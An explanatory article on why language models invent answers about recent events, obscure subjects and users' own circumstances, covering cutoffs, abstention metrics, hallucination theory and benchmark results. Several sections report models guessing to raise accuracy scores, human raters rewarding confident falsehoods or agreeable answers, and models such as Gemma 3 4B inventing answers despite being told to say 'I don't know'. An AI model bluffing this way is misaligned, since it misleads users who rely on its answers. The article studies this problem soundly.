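# Why language models invent answers about recent events, niche subjects and users' own circumstances, and whether they can learn to say they do not know

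## What differs between a model's training data and the questions people ask it?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. People look things up with chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on these models, and sometimes the reply is specific, plausible and false, with no basis in anything the model learned or received. Researchers call this hallucination or confabulation; a plainer name is "invented answer". Invented answers seem likely when people ask about recent events, obscure subjects or their own affairs, because the text the model learned from either lacked the facts or barely mentioned them.

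### How a model comes by its facts

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers gather a very large body of text and have the model predict each next word. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that breaks off after "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model's first predictions are close to random. Training then repeatedly adjusts its weights, the large set of numbers that determine its output, to make the words that actually followed slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), the weights come to encode grammar, style and many facts.

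A model's weights do not contain dated pages that it can consult before it answers. OpenAI states that its models keep no copies of their training text, though a model can reproduce some passages word for word. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes a change to the training of its open model, Apertus 1.5, meant to prevent such reproduction.

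The text a model is trained on is its training snapshot, and the date the text ends is the cutoff. European law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the Swiss institute gives a single pretraining cutoff for Apertus, 28 April 2026. Commercial snapshots are less uniform. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company's own web crawl ran from about March 2013 to May 2026, while other datasets cover various periods, some as late as August. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, also mentions datasets with varying cutoffs. A single declared date is therefore a considerable simplification, and it can differ from the effective cutoff, the point at which the model's knowledge declines in tests.

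A freshly pretrained model continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of requests with good replies, adjusting its weights in the same way as in pretraining. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies, a scoring system built on human preferences or automatic checks rates them, and training shifts the weights towards the kind of reply that scored well. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that developers often use post-training to reduce hallucinations. Whether the model replies "I don't know" depends heavily on what post-training rewards.

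A released model's weights stay the same unless its developer trains it further. The model can use a user's correction, a pasted document or search results for as long as that text remains in its context, but none of this changes the weights, so the next user gets the same model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the training summaries provides for further training after release and calls for an updated summary when it happens. Between these updates, the training data becomes increasingly out of date. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), the model reached the European market on 23 April 2026 with a web crawl that had ended in about December.

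### Distribution shift and the four gaps

Distribution shift is a difference between the questions and facts in a language model's training and those it encounters in use. A taxi driver faces a similar shift after learning a city from an atlas and a year of trips around the centre, then taking a job at the airport. Passengers now ask for outlying suburbs, a hotel that opened last month, a street that has since become one-way, and "my sister's place". The driver is as capable as before, but the mix of requests is different from the one the driver learned from.

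Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, put the idea in a formula, which in words reads:

test questions = α × familiar kind + (1 − α) × unfamiliar kind

Here α is the share of familiar questions, and the developer does not know in advance what the unfamiliar ones will look like. Suppose a model gets 90% of familiar questions right and 40% of unfamiliar ones. The same model scores 85% if nine questions in ten are familiar and 65% if half are. A system that declined every unfamiliar question would miss the 40% it could have answered correctly, which is why Kamath and colleagues treat spotting unusual questions and spotting likely errors as separate tasks.

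Questions can fall outside a chatbot's training data for several reasons, which are easiest to tell apart with an imagined model whose training data ends in December 2023. Models on sale in 2026 have later cutoffs, but the older date makes the answers easy to check. Four people ask this model about the Olympic Games.

Users may ask about events that happened after the training data was collected, such as who won the men's 100 metres at the 2024 Games in Paris. The data includes previews, schedules and discussion of the favourites, so the model can produce a convincing sentence about the final even though the data doesn't include the result.

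The answer to "Which city most recently hosted the Summer Olympics?" has changed. Tokyo was correct in December 2023 and appeared on a great many pages, so the model's weights still store that answer and there is no obvious gap. The model lacks the later text that would replace it.

A model may be unable to answer "Who carried Tuvalu's flag at the opening ceremony in 2008?" even though the ceremony took place fifteen years before the cutoff, because the answer is rare in the training data. Only a few pages give the name, while much more text describes the ceremony without it, so the model may not learn to connect the two. On still more obscure subjects, the training data may contain nothing.

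"Can I get a refund on my ticket for the final?" is a question about a user-specific fact. The right answer depends on the user's circumstances, but the model receives only the question. Even if it had learned every published refund policy, it would still face several possible answers, because it can't tell which ticket the user holds or who sold it. The other three questions can be answered with a search engine, but this one can't be answered until the user says more.

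The gaps overlap. A village council's decision last week is both recent and obscure, and answering "what is my local tax rate?" requires a figure that changes every year and an address the model was never given.

A newer snapshot helps with some of this. It covers new events up to its own cutoff, but not later ones. For changed facts, it adds the current answer without removing the old one. A crawl that reaches back to 2013 contains years of pages that name Tokyo, or Rio de Janeiro before it, as the latest host of the Summer Olympics. A newer snapshot helps with a rare fact only if somebody has written more about the subject in the meantime, or if the developer has found pages that the earlier snapshot missed. It cannot supply user-specific facts. OpenAI may train on some users' conversations, depending on their settings, but it also filters the data to reduce personal information, and no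 snapshot can contain a circumstance that arose after it was taken.

### What the model can reply

A model can answer a question correctly without knowing the answer. Noah Lyles was world champion in 2023 and then won the 100 metres at the Paris Olympics, so a model with no record of the Paris race can still get the winner right by naming the favourite.

An outdated answer, which was once true but is presented as current, differs from an invented answer, which was never in the evidence. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) insist on this difference in *HalluLens*, using the latest Summer Olympics as their example. They argue that an answer that agrees with old training data can be factually wrong without being a hallucination. Other authors count any factual error as a hallucination. The distinction is useful because newer text can correct an outdated answer, whereas the right response to a question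 that prompts an invented one may be to decline. A false denial is a third kind of error, in which the model has no record of a real event and states that it did not happen.

Abstention includes saying "I don't know", asking for missing information, and otherwise declining to answer for lack of knowledge. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, describe it as a spectrum that includes partial abstentions such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be…". The grading instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) also accept a reply that points out a problem in the question. For the ticket, the best way to abstain is to ask the user a question. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it described clarifying questions as the ideal response to ambiguous requests.

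The four Olympic questions could draw these replies:

| Question | Correct | Invented | Outdated | False denial | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New event: 100 metres, Paris 2024 | Noah Lyles | Another sprinter, with a winning time | None: the race had no earlier result | "The 2024 Games have not taken place" | "I have no results from those Games" |
| Changed fact: latest host city | Paris | Madrid | Tokyo | "There have been no Summer Games since Tokyo" | "I can't tell whether there has been one since my data ends" |
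| Rare fact: Tuvalu's flag, 2008 | Logona Esau | A plausible Tuvaluan name | None: the fact cannot change | "Tuvalu sent no team in 2008" | "I don't know who carried it" |
| User-specific fact: ticket refund | Possible only by luck, or once the user supplies the terms | "Yes, up to 14 days before the event" | A refund rule the seller has since dropped | "Tickets are not on sale yet" | "Which ticket is it, and who sold it to you?" |

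Over-abstention has no column because it uses the same words as an ordinary abstention, and differs only in that the model could have answered correctly. "I don't know who carried it" is a proper abstention unless the model learned the name. It is also over-abstention to ask which ticket it is when the user has pasted the ticket's terms into the conversation, or to decline the Paris questions when the model has the results in its context.

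When a user pastes in text, an answer can contradict that text or contradict the world, and surveys of the field usually distinguish the two. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of the first, in which an article reports that the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine and a summary claims that the regulator rejected it. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) classes such cases as errors of faithfulness and errors about the world as errors of factuality. An "intrinsic" hallucination contradicts the supplied text, but the meaning of "extrinsic" varies. In that survey, an extrinsic hallucination adds something the supplied text cannot confirm, while Bang and colleagues use the word for output inconsistent with the training data.

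### Counting answers, errors and abstentions

Suppose a model receives 100 questions. It answers 60, gets 15 of those wrong, and abstains on the other 40. Its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 60%. Its selective risk, the share of its answers that are wrong, is 15 out of 60, or 25%, and this is the error rate that applies to someone reading an answer. Wrong answers also make up 15% of all the questions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that these two error rates are different, and a method that caps the share of wrong answers among all questions does not necessarily cap selective risk at the same level.

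In the usual set-up, the system attaches a confidence score to each candidate answer and releases the answer only if the score reaches a threshold. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this approach to work by Chow in 1970 on when a classifier should refuse to decide. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises selective risk as well. Neither figure means much without the other, since a model that answers one easy question correctly and declines ninety-nine has a selective risk of zero but a coverage of only 1%.

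Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. The model above was right on 45 of its 60 answers, so it was well calibrated overall if it put 75% confidence on every answer, and overconfident if it put 95% on every one. But even good calibration may not help a model decide when to abstain, because a uniform 75% doesn't show which 15 answers to withhold. Badly calibrated scores can still be useful for this. Suppose the model put 90% on each of the 45 right answers and 80% on each of the 15 wrong ones. These scores are badly calibrated, since most answers given at 80% should be right and none were, but a threshold of 85% would remove every error. Kamath and colleagues point out that selective answering depends on the order of the confidence scores, while calibration depends on their actual values.

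Over-abstention is harder to count, because it depends on what the model would have said if it had answered. If it would have got 4 of its 40 declined questions right, those 4 are its over-abstentions. Many studies use a shortcut, such as the tally that Wen and colleagues set out, in which a person labels each question in advance as one to answer or one to decline. Any abstention on a question labelled answerable then counts against the model. If the labeller had marked all 100 questions as answerable, the tally would show 40 over-abstentions, including 36 on questions the model would have got wrong.

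Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, hides most of this. The model above scores 45%. A second model that answers all 100 questions and gets 55 wrong also scores 45%, because accuracy counts both "I don't know" and an invented name as not correct. Yet the first model gave users 15 false statements and the second gave 55. Anthropic (2026) therefore marks each reply in its factual tests as right, wrong or declined. Scoring by accuracy alone also rewards guessing. If the first model guessed on the 40 questions it declined, it would get 4 right and 36 wrong, and its score would rise to 49%. Kalai and colleagues see this incentive in most current benchmarks.

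## Why does a model answer when it never learned the fact?

In May 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. A gap in the training data would explain why the model didn't know the date, but not why it answered anyway. The most developed explanation is statistical. Pretraining leads a model to produce plausible details whether or not it has learned them, and the usual ways of scoring a finished assistant give developers little reason to train it to stop.

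### Good predictions can be false statements

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, start with a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch at Salumeria last Tuesday. It is a good prediction of what people write online, just as "sandwich" is a good suggestion for a phone keyboard to offer after "tuna". But if a program makes up sentences like it, nearly all of them will be false. Pretraining rewards only prediction, and the model then writes using the same probabilities it uses to predict.

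Facts like this are arbitrary, meaning that they can't be worked out from a rule. Training can teach a model how numbers are ordered, so it can work out that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that pair. It can't work out Wilkins's lunch or a stranger's birthday this way. If it has never come across the fact, it can learn only what such facts usually look like.

The argument also needs a definition of calibration for generated text. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear in real text with the same probability, on average.

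### Estimating what the training data missed

A method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 can help estimate how much of what people write is missing from the training snapshot. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species that appear in the log only once. The chance that her next bird belongs to a species not yet in the log is about 20%.

To see why, suppose we remove one of the 100 entries at random. Its species is missing from the other 99 only if it was one of the 20 species seen once, which happens 20% of the time. The next sighting is compared with 100 entries instead of 99, so its chance of being a new species is about the same.

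Kalai and Vempala apply this to facts. If 20% of the factual statements in a snapshot appear exactly once, then about 20% of further statements from the same sources will be absent from it. A calibrated model therefore has to spend at least roughly that share of its output on statements it never saw. It can't tell which of those are true, and the false candidates vastly outnumber the true ones, so almost all of that share is false. Their simplest result is:

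hallucination rate ≥ share of one-off facts − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and the inequality holds for at least 99% of the training sets that the sources might have produced. The third term is negligible for facts such as what someone ate for lunch, because the possible falsehoods are almost endless. The last term shrinks as n grows. If half of all posts about lunches appear only once, a calibrated model invents about half the lunches it writes about.

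The number of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how many other facts are missing from it altogether. The model's errors need not fall on these one-off facts, since it may well memorise a birthday from a single obituary.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that even a badly calibrated model will, with high probability, produce falsehoods if it assigns any probability to statements outside its training data. They call this probability innovation. More training data alone does not remove the problem. Calibration matters because it forces the model to assign probability to statements it has not seen. A model that only repeated training sentences would make no errors in this framework, but it would predict new text very badly.

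Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on data where they controlled which statements were true. They deliberately made a model less calibrated by concentrating its probability on well-learned facts, and it hallucinated less. Their evidence supports the direction of the effect, but they don't claim to have confirmed the exact size of the bound.

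### From writing to a yes-or-no test

Kalai and Vempala's model had no prompts and could not abstain. The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues adds both, by comparing a model's writing with its performance on a classification problem called "Is-It-Valid". Half the items in this test are valid texts, drawn in the proportions of real training text, and the other half are errors picked at random. The model's own probabilities serve as the classifier. It accepts a text as valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. Without prompts, the result is:

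err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid items that it misclassifies.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts, counting only plausible ones.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and the share of real text that those same texts make up.

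The factor of two follows from considering both kinds of misclassification. Each error that the model wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as high. The model can also wrongly reject valid text. If it is calibrated, it generates rejected texts about as often as they occur in real writing. Each valid text among them has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, and the other rejected texts it generates must be errors.

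A single unknown birthday shows how the terms combine. If we ignore leap years and, for the moment, the answer "I don't know", one date is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. The model accepts nothing, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, almost identical to the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

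When there are many people and some of them appear in the training data, the bound depends on the singleton rate, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model, one that has had only pretraining, to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts corrections that, for a perfectly calibrated model, lower the guaranteed minimum to about 19% with a billion training examples and to below 8% with a million. The paper also describes a calibrated algorithm whose error rate barely exceeds the singleton rate, so the bound can't be much higher.

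That algorithm also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. It memorises every birthday it has seen. For anyone else, it abstains at the same rate as the training sources would for that question, and otherwise picks a date at random. Its abstention rate therefore depends on how often the sources admit ignorance, not on what the algorithm has learned.

### What the theorem leaves out

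The 2025 theorem assumes that the training data contains no errors, that there is one way to write each fact, and that each answer is independent of the others. Kalai and colleagues expect real conditions to produce more errors. The bound also needs δ to be small, which they expect after pretraining. If the model gave the accepted texts too much or too little probability overall, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, so training should remove the discrepancy. Consistent with this, OpenAI's multiple-choice tests found GPT-4 well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The theorem therefore describes base models, and a finished assistant can make fewer errors by departing from calibration.

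A low singleton rate doesn't guarantee correct answers either. Kalai and Vempala note that authors advertise their work on personal pages, CVs and indexes, so most publications should appear many times in the training data. The theory therefore doesn't explain why models invent references, which are among their best-known inventions. In a newer version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that this may happen because the network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Very recent papers may be an exception. Kalai and Vempala note that a paper published in the last day or so of the snapshot may not have been mentioned anywhere else yet.

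For chatbot users, the bound's most important assumption is that questions arrive in the same proportions as in training. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, with 40 for each of 20 celebrities and one for each of 200 private individuals. The singleton rate is 20%, so if users ask about birthdays in the same proportions, about a fifth of their questions will concern people who are absent from the data. A genealogist working through a parish register, however, will ask almost entirely about absent people, and a model that always supplies a date will be wrong nearly every time. The bound therefore gives no error rate for live questions, which may involve far more unseen facts than the training text suggests.

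Kalai and colleagues call the assumption that prompts match the training data unrealistic and expect more errors when it fails, but they don't calculate how many more. They mention this mismatch, called distribution shift, only as a further cause of error. Their example is a question about whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which a model may get wrong because it has seen little text like it.

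Of the four gaps, the theory fits rare facts best. It fits new events less well because they are often less arbitrary than birthdays. Favourites tend to win races, for example, so a guess can have a fair chance of being right. The theory hardly fits changed facts. Das and Srivastava explain that in Kalai and Vempala's framework, a statement counts as true if it occurs in the source of the training text. By that standard, the outdated statement "Tokyo hosted the latest Summer Olympics" is a fact, and it appears thousands of times. User-specific facts are outside the theory because it defines errors using only the prompt and response. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a user who asks about phones and means landlines.

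### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training could in principle teach a model to decline whenever it would otherwise guess. But developers have a reason not to go that far, because guessing raises accuracy scores. An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, the same as a wrong answer.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but an abstention could still score lower than a fairly good reply that contained invented facts. The 2026 paper shows the effect of this scoring on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

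Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by benchmark scores, so a scoring rule can shape a model even if nobody trains on the test. This argument about developers' incentives is plausible, but it doesn't show that benchmarks cause models to invent answers. The papers don't measure how many invented answers would disappear if the incentives changed.

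Their remedy is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. Let t be the confidence a model should have before it answers. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the chance of being right, p, exceeds the threshold, t.

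For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, but the 2026 paper has 3.) If a model has a 50% chance of being right, its average score is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 point if it answers, and zero if it abstains. At 75% the two choices are equal, and at 90% answering scores 0.6 points on average. If t is zero, there is no penalty, and guessing again scores better on average than abstaining.

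### Would better scoring be enough?

Kalai and colleagues tested the idea of stating the scoring rules, using four leading models of late 2025. As a simple safeguard against invention, each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. In the usual test, where the question doesn't mention scoring, this sharply reduced errors. Going by the published scores, GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of all questions to 14%. But its accuracy also fell, from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard.

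The researchers then added the scoring rules to each question. The table shows scores without and with the safeguard, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Model | Accuracy, rules not stated | Accuracy, model told to guess | Score with a stated one-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
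| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the rules are stated, the safeguard improves every score, but the gain in the middle column comes partly from a change in procedure. Where the rules did not allow abstention, the researchers used a different version of the safeguard, which picked the better of the two answers. This change is legitimate because a model can adapt only to rules it knows.

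The experiment also shows that stating a penalty doesn't make a model good at judging when to answer. All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but without the safeguard, each had a negative score when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, so it would have done better to decline every question. The threshold rule works only if the model estimates its chance of being right fairly accurately. A model that estimates a 90% chance when the true chance is 50% will answer at t = 0.75 and lose a point on average. Better scoring can reward a model for acting on its uncertainty, but it doesn't ensure that the model's estimate is accurate on unfamiliar questions, and training with such penalties has the same limitation.

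Another objection, which Kalai and colleagues concede, is that users rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers. The right confidence threshold also depends on the situation, since an invented acronym usually does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. Developers have to choose a default, and a model's score on test questions that state a threshold may be a poor guide to how it behaves when users don't give one.

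Wei Xing, an assistant professor, doubts that a cautious default would survive commercially. In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, he accepts that confidence thresholds would reduce hallucinations but argues that they would spoil the experience for users, who want confident answers to any question. He adds that judging whether an answer is reliable takes more computing than guessing, and would even if chips and energy became cheaper. The safeguard in the 2026 experiment supports his point about computing, since it needs two answers and a comparison instead of one answer.

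Some evidence supports his view of users. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) cites experiments by Nirman, Weizman and Azaria in which many people preferred falsehoods stated confidently or without a warning to an open admission of ignorance. It also cites Sharma and colleagues, who found that human preference data can favour agreeable or convincing answers over true ones. This is a problem for scoring reform. Developers use human preferences in reinforcement learning, so a company could correct every benchmark and still reward bluffing through its human raters.

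But people might choose differently than they did in an experiment when a mistake costs them money or harms their health. How often the model would decline to answer them also depends on what they ask. With the safeguard and no stated rules, GPT-5 declined about 44% of SimpleQA, but that test is made up of obscure questions, such as which years Santa Anna served as vice president. A person who mostly wants help with letters and recipes would see far fewer refusals at the same threshold. Xing's objection is strongest for a general chatbot with one strict setting for everyone, and weaker for a product whose users know they rely on it for facts.

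### Do proofs of inevitability allow for "I don't know"?

Several papers claim to prove that language models will always hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues reject this as a general claim with a counterexample. A program could combine a calculator with a fixed database of questions and answers, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never invent anything, but it could answer only a narrow range of questions.

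The proofs from computability theory mostly concern systems that have to answer. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop running, so a system that must answer yes or no to every such question will get some wrong. Imamura asks how far this limit still applies when a system may abstain. Such a system can avoid all errors by never answering, so the useful question is how much it can answer without ever being wrong.

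Imamura's example is a consistent set of axioms rich enough for ordinary arithmetic. He shows that if a computer program always replies, even if only to abstain, and is never wrong, it must abstain on some statements that the axioms can prove or refute. If it couldn't abstain, it would get some of them wrong. This is a worst-case result about formal questions, and Imamura doesn't use it to estimate how often chatbots err. It doesn't apply to simpler systems, such as arithmetic with addition alone, and it doesn't prevent a model from declining to guess a birthday.

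In *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), Bastounis and colleagues prove a related theorem about systems that give equally correct answers to different wordings of the same question. If such a system always answers, it must hallucinate infinitely often on some kinds of problem, including one within basic arithmetic. The solution is again a function that tells the system when to give up. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that current language models have the required consistency, so they don't apply the theorem directly to them.

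Suzuki and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that errors may be unavoidable on infinitely many inputs but can still be extremely rare in use. They prove that enough good training data, with suitable algorithms, can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as one likes. They also count an explanation of why a question has no yes-or-no answer as an acceptable reply. But their analysis assumes that the set of acceptable answers stays fixed over time, so it does not cover facts that change.

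*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (Bowen Xu, 2025) centres on this kind of change. Xu agrees that data can make errors rare when test questions resemble the training data. In an open world, however, the future may not follow past patterns, and people will bring tasks that nobody foresaw. A model then has to generalise from what it has learned, and some of its generalisations will fail. Xu treats an outdated answer as a separate kind of error, much as Bang and colleagues do.

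Xu also objects that a model that abstained whenever it hadn't memorised the answer would be useless. A model told that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x, for example, should be able to work out 1 × 2. This is a good argument against declining everything unfamiliar, but a model could still decline only when a generalisation looks unsafe. Xu's more serious objection is that the model may not recognise those cases, because any detector of bad answers has also learned from past examples and can fail on new ones.

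Xu's argument is conceptual and gives no error rate, so it can't show whether such failures would be common or rare. It does explain why letting a system abstain doesn't guarantee reliability on live questions. A system can always make fewer errors by answering less, but to remain useful it has to distinguish the unfamiliar questions it can answer from those it can't, and no theorem here guarantees that it will do so when the questions change.

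## What do models say about events and changes after their training data ends?

Events that happen after a model's training data ends are a useful test of whether it recognises what it doesn't know, because the data can't contain reports of them. Facts that changed shortly before the data ended test whether the model uses the new answer when most of its training text gives the old one. For both tests, researchers need to know where the model's knowledge ends, and the cutoff a developer declares is only a rough guide.

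### Finding the effective cutoff

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) measures a model's perplexity, or how badly it predicts a text, on versions of Wikipedia articles from different dates. Perplexity is low on pages the model has learned well, so the date with the lowest perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for that material.

For many models, the effective cutoff was earlier than the reported one. A major cause is that many developers train on CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages that contains many older copies of Wikipedia articles. Developers run software to remove duplicates, but it misses copies that differ slightly. Only models trained on the Pile dataset had effective cutoffs that closely matched their reported ones. The Pile contains less CommonCrawl text, and its makers deliberately repeated one dated copy of Wikipedia. A version of the model Pythia trained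 without those repeats had an earlier effective cutoff.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) compared perplexity estimates with the known cutoffs of 13 base models. The estimates were off by 2.71 years on average. For OLMo 2 7B, whose data ends in December 2023, perplexity was lowest on text from September 2018. The method may still serve its original purpose. If a model learned most of its Wikipedia from old copies, an early date may describe that knowledge correctly, even though it is a poor guide to when the developer stopped collecting data.

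Their alternative was to give each model the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and check whether "was" or "will" was more probable as the next word. The model's implied current year is the first year for which present and future verbs are more probable than past ones. For the same 13 models, that year differed from the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average.

Both methods need the model's word probabilities, which companies often don't reveal. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) instead asked models about dated news. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, grouped them by story, and had a language model draft some 8,400 questions. They checked the drafts by hand and kept 1,713 whose answers were unpredictable before the news came out. A tennis score could qualify, for example, but not the date of Cinco de Mayo.

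The questions cover the whole period, with about seven a week. A second language model scored each reply from 0 to 2 against a reference answer, and its scores agreed well with those of two people on a sample of 500 questions. An algorithm then looked for changepoints, the dates at which the average score shifts. It splits the scores into consecutive periods that fit them as closely as possible, but adds a penalty for each extra split, so one bad week doesn't count as a cutoff.

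The three models that Pęzik and colleagues discuss in most detail are Grok-4 from xAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI:

| Model | Declared cutoff | Detected drops | Cutoff the model gave when asked | Questions declined in each period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | Late 2023 | 6.5% at first, 77% at the end |
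| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | April 2024 | 29%, then 47%, then 95% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | September 2021 | 6%, then 32% |

Grok-4 scored about 1.7 out of 2 on news from 2021 until late 2024, and its score then dropped near its declared training cutoff. GPT-OSS-120B's score dropped in September 2023, ten months before its declared cutoff. It averaged only 0.72 before the drop and 0.19 afterwards, so it went from patchy knowledge to almost none.

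Claude Sonnet 4's average fell in two steps, from 1.25 to 0.93 and then to 0.05. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its initial training data may have ended in early 2023 and that Anthropic added a more limited selection of later text. But in their results, eleven models from nine developers, including Google, Meta, Mistral and Amazon, have their first drop in the same two weeks of February 2023, and it is unlikely that nine companies all ended a training stage then. The questions may instead become harder at that point, or the companies may share a source of web data that contains less text from then on.

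The models' own stated cutoffs were often the least accurate. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, which was the declared cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Copies of ChatGPT's early replies are common online, so a later model may have learned that chatbots give this date, regardless of what its own training data contains.

### Why the last months are thin

Even when a declared cutoff is accurate, a model may know little about the months just before it. Pęzik and colleagues keep a live leaderboard of models' average scores for each month of news. As of August 2026, its newest models were from late 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic declares an August 2025 cutoff, averaged 1.50 on news from December 2024, 1.09 for January 2025, 0.62 for February and zero for June. GPT-5 scored 1.86 for May 2024 but only 0.51 for September, the last month before its declared cutoff.

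A likely reason is that people keep writing about an event long after it happens. A court verdict from the last month of a snapshot appears only in the first news reports, while one from two years earlier also appears in encyclopaedia articles, appeals, interviews and passing mentions, which give the model many more chances to learn it. A model can therefore fail to learn an event well enough to answer questions about it, even when the snapshot contains it.

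The period of thin coverage before a model's cutoff isn't always long. Gemini 3 Pro, with a declared cutoff of January 2025, scored 1.57 on news from November 2024, then 0.63 for December and 0.14 for January. Models may differ because companies collect and weight their newest text differently, but the scores alone aren't enough to establish this.

A model may also have learned about events after its declared cutoff. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out that the declared date may cover only pretraining, while the developer collects post-training data later. They asked a version of GPT-4o with a declared cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added an instruction that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November.

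GPT-4o may have guessed the day rather than learned it, since Paleka and colleagues note that newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October. In either case, the instruction turned a refusal into a specific answer without adding any facts about the meeting. Whether GPT-4o answered therefore depended partly on the cutoff it had been given, as well as on what it had learned. The firmest limit on how recent a model's information can be is its release date, but even that fails if the developer later adds news to its instructions.

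### Declining and inventing after the cutoff

Pęzik and colleagues told every model not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it didn't know. After the last detected drop, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of questions and GPT-4o declined nearly as many, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, declined only 13%. Google makes both Gemini and Gemma, so models from the same company can differ widely.

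Gemma 3 4B's scores give an idea of how often it invented answers. After the drop it averaged 0.14 out of 2, so it earned credit on at most 14% of questions, even if every point came from a half-right answer. It declined another 13%, which means that at least 73% of the questions received an answer that earned nothing, despite the instruction. Its answers about older news weren't much better, so most of its trouble with recent events is trouble with news in general. Before the drop it averaged 0.36 and declined almost nothing, so at least 63% of its answers again earned no credit.

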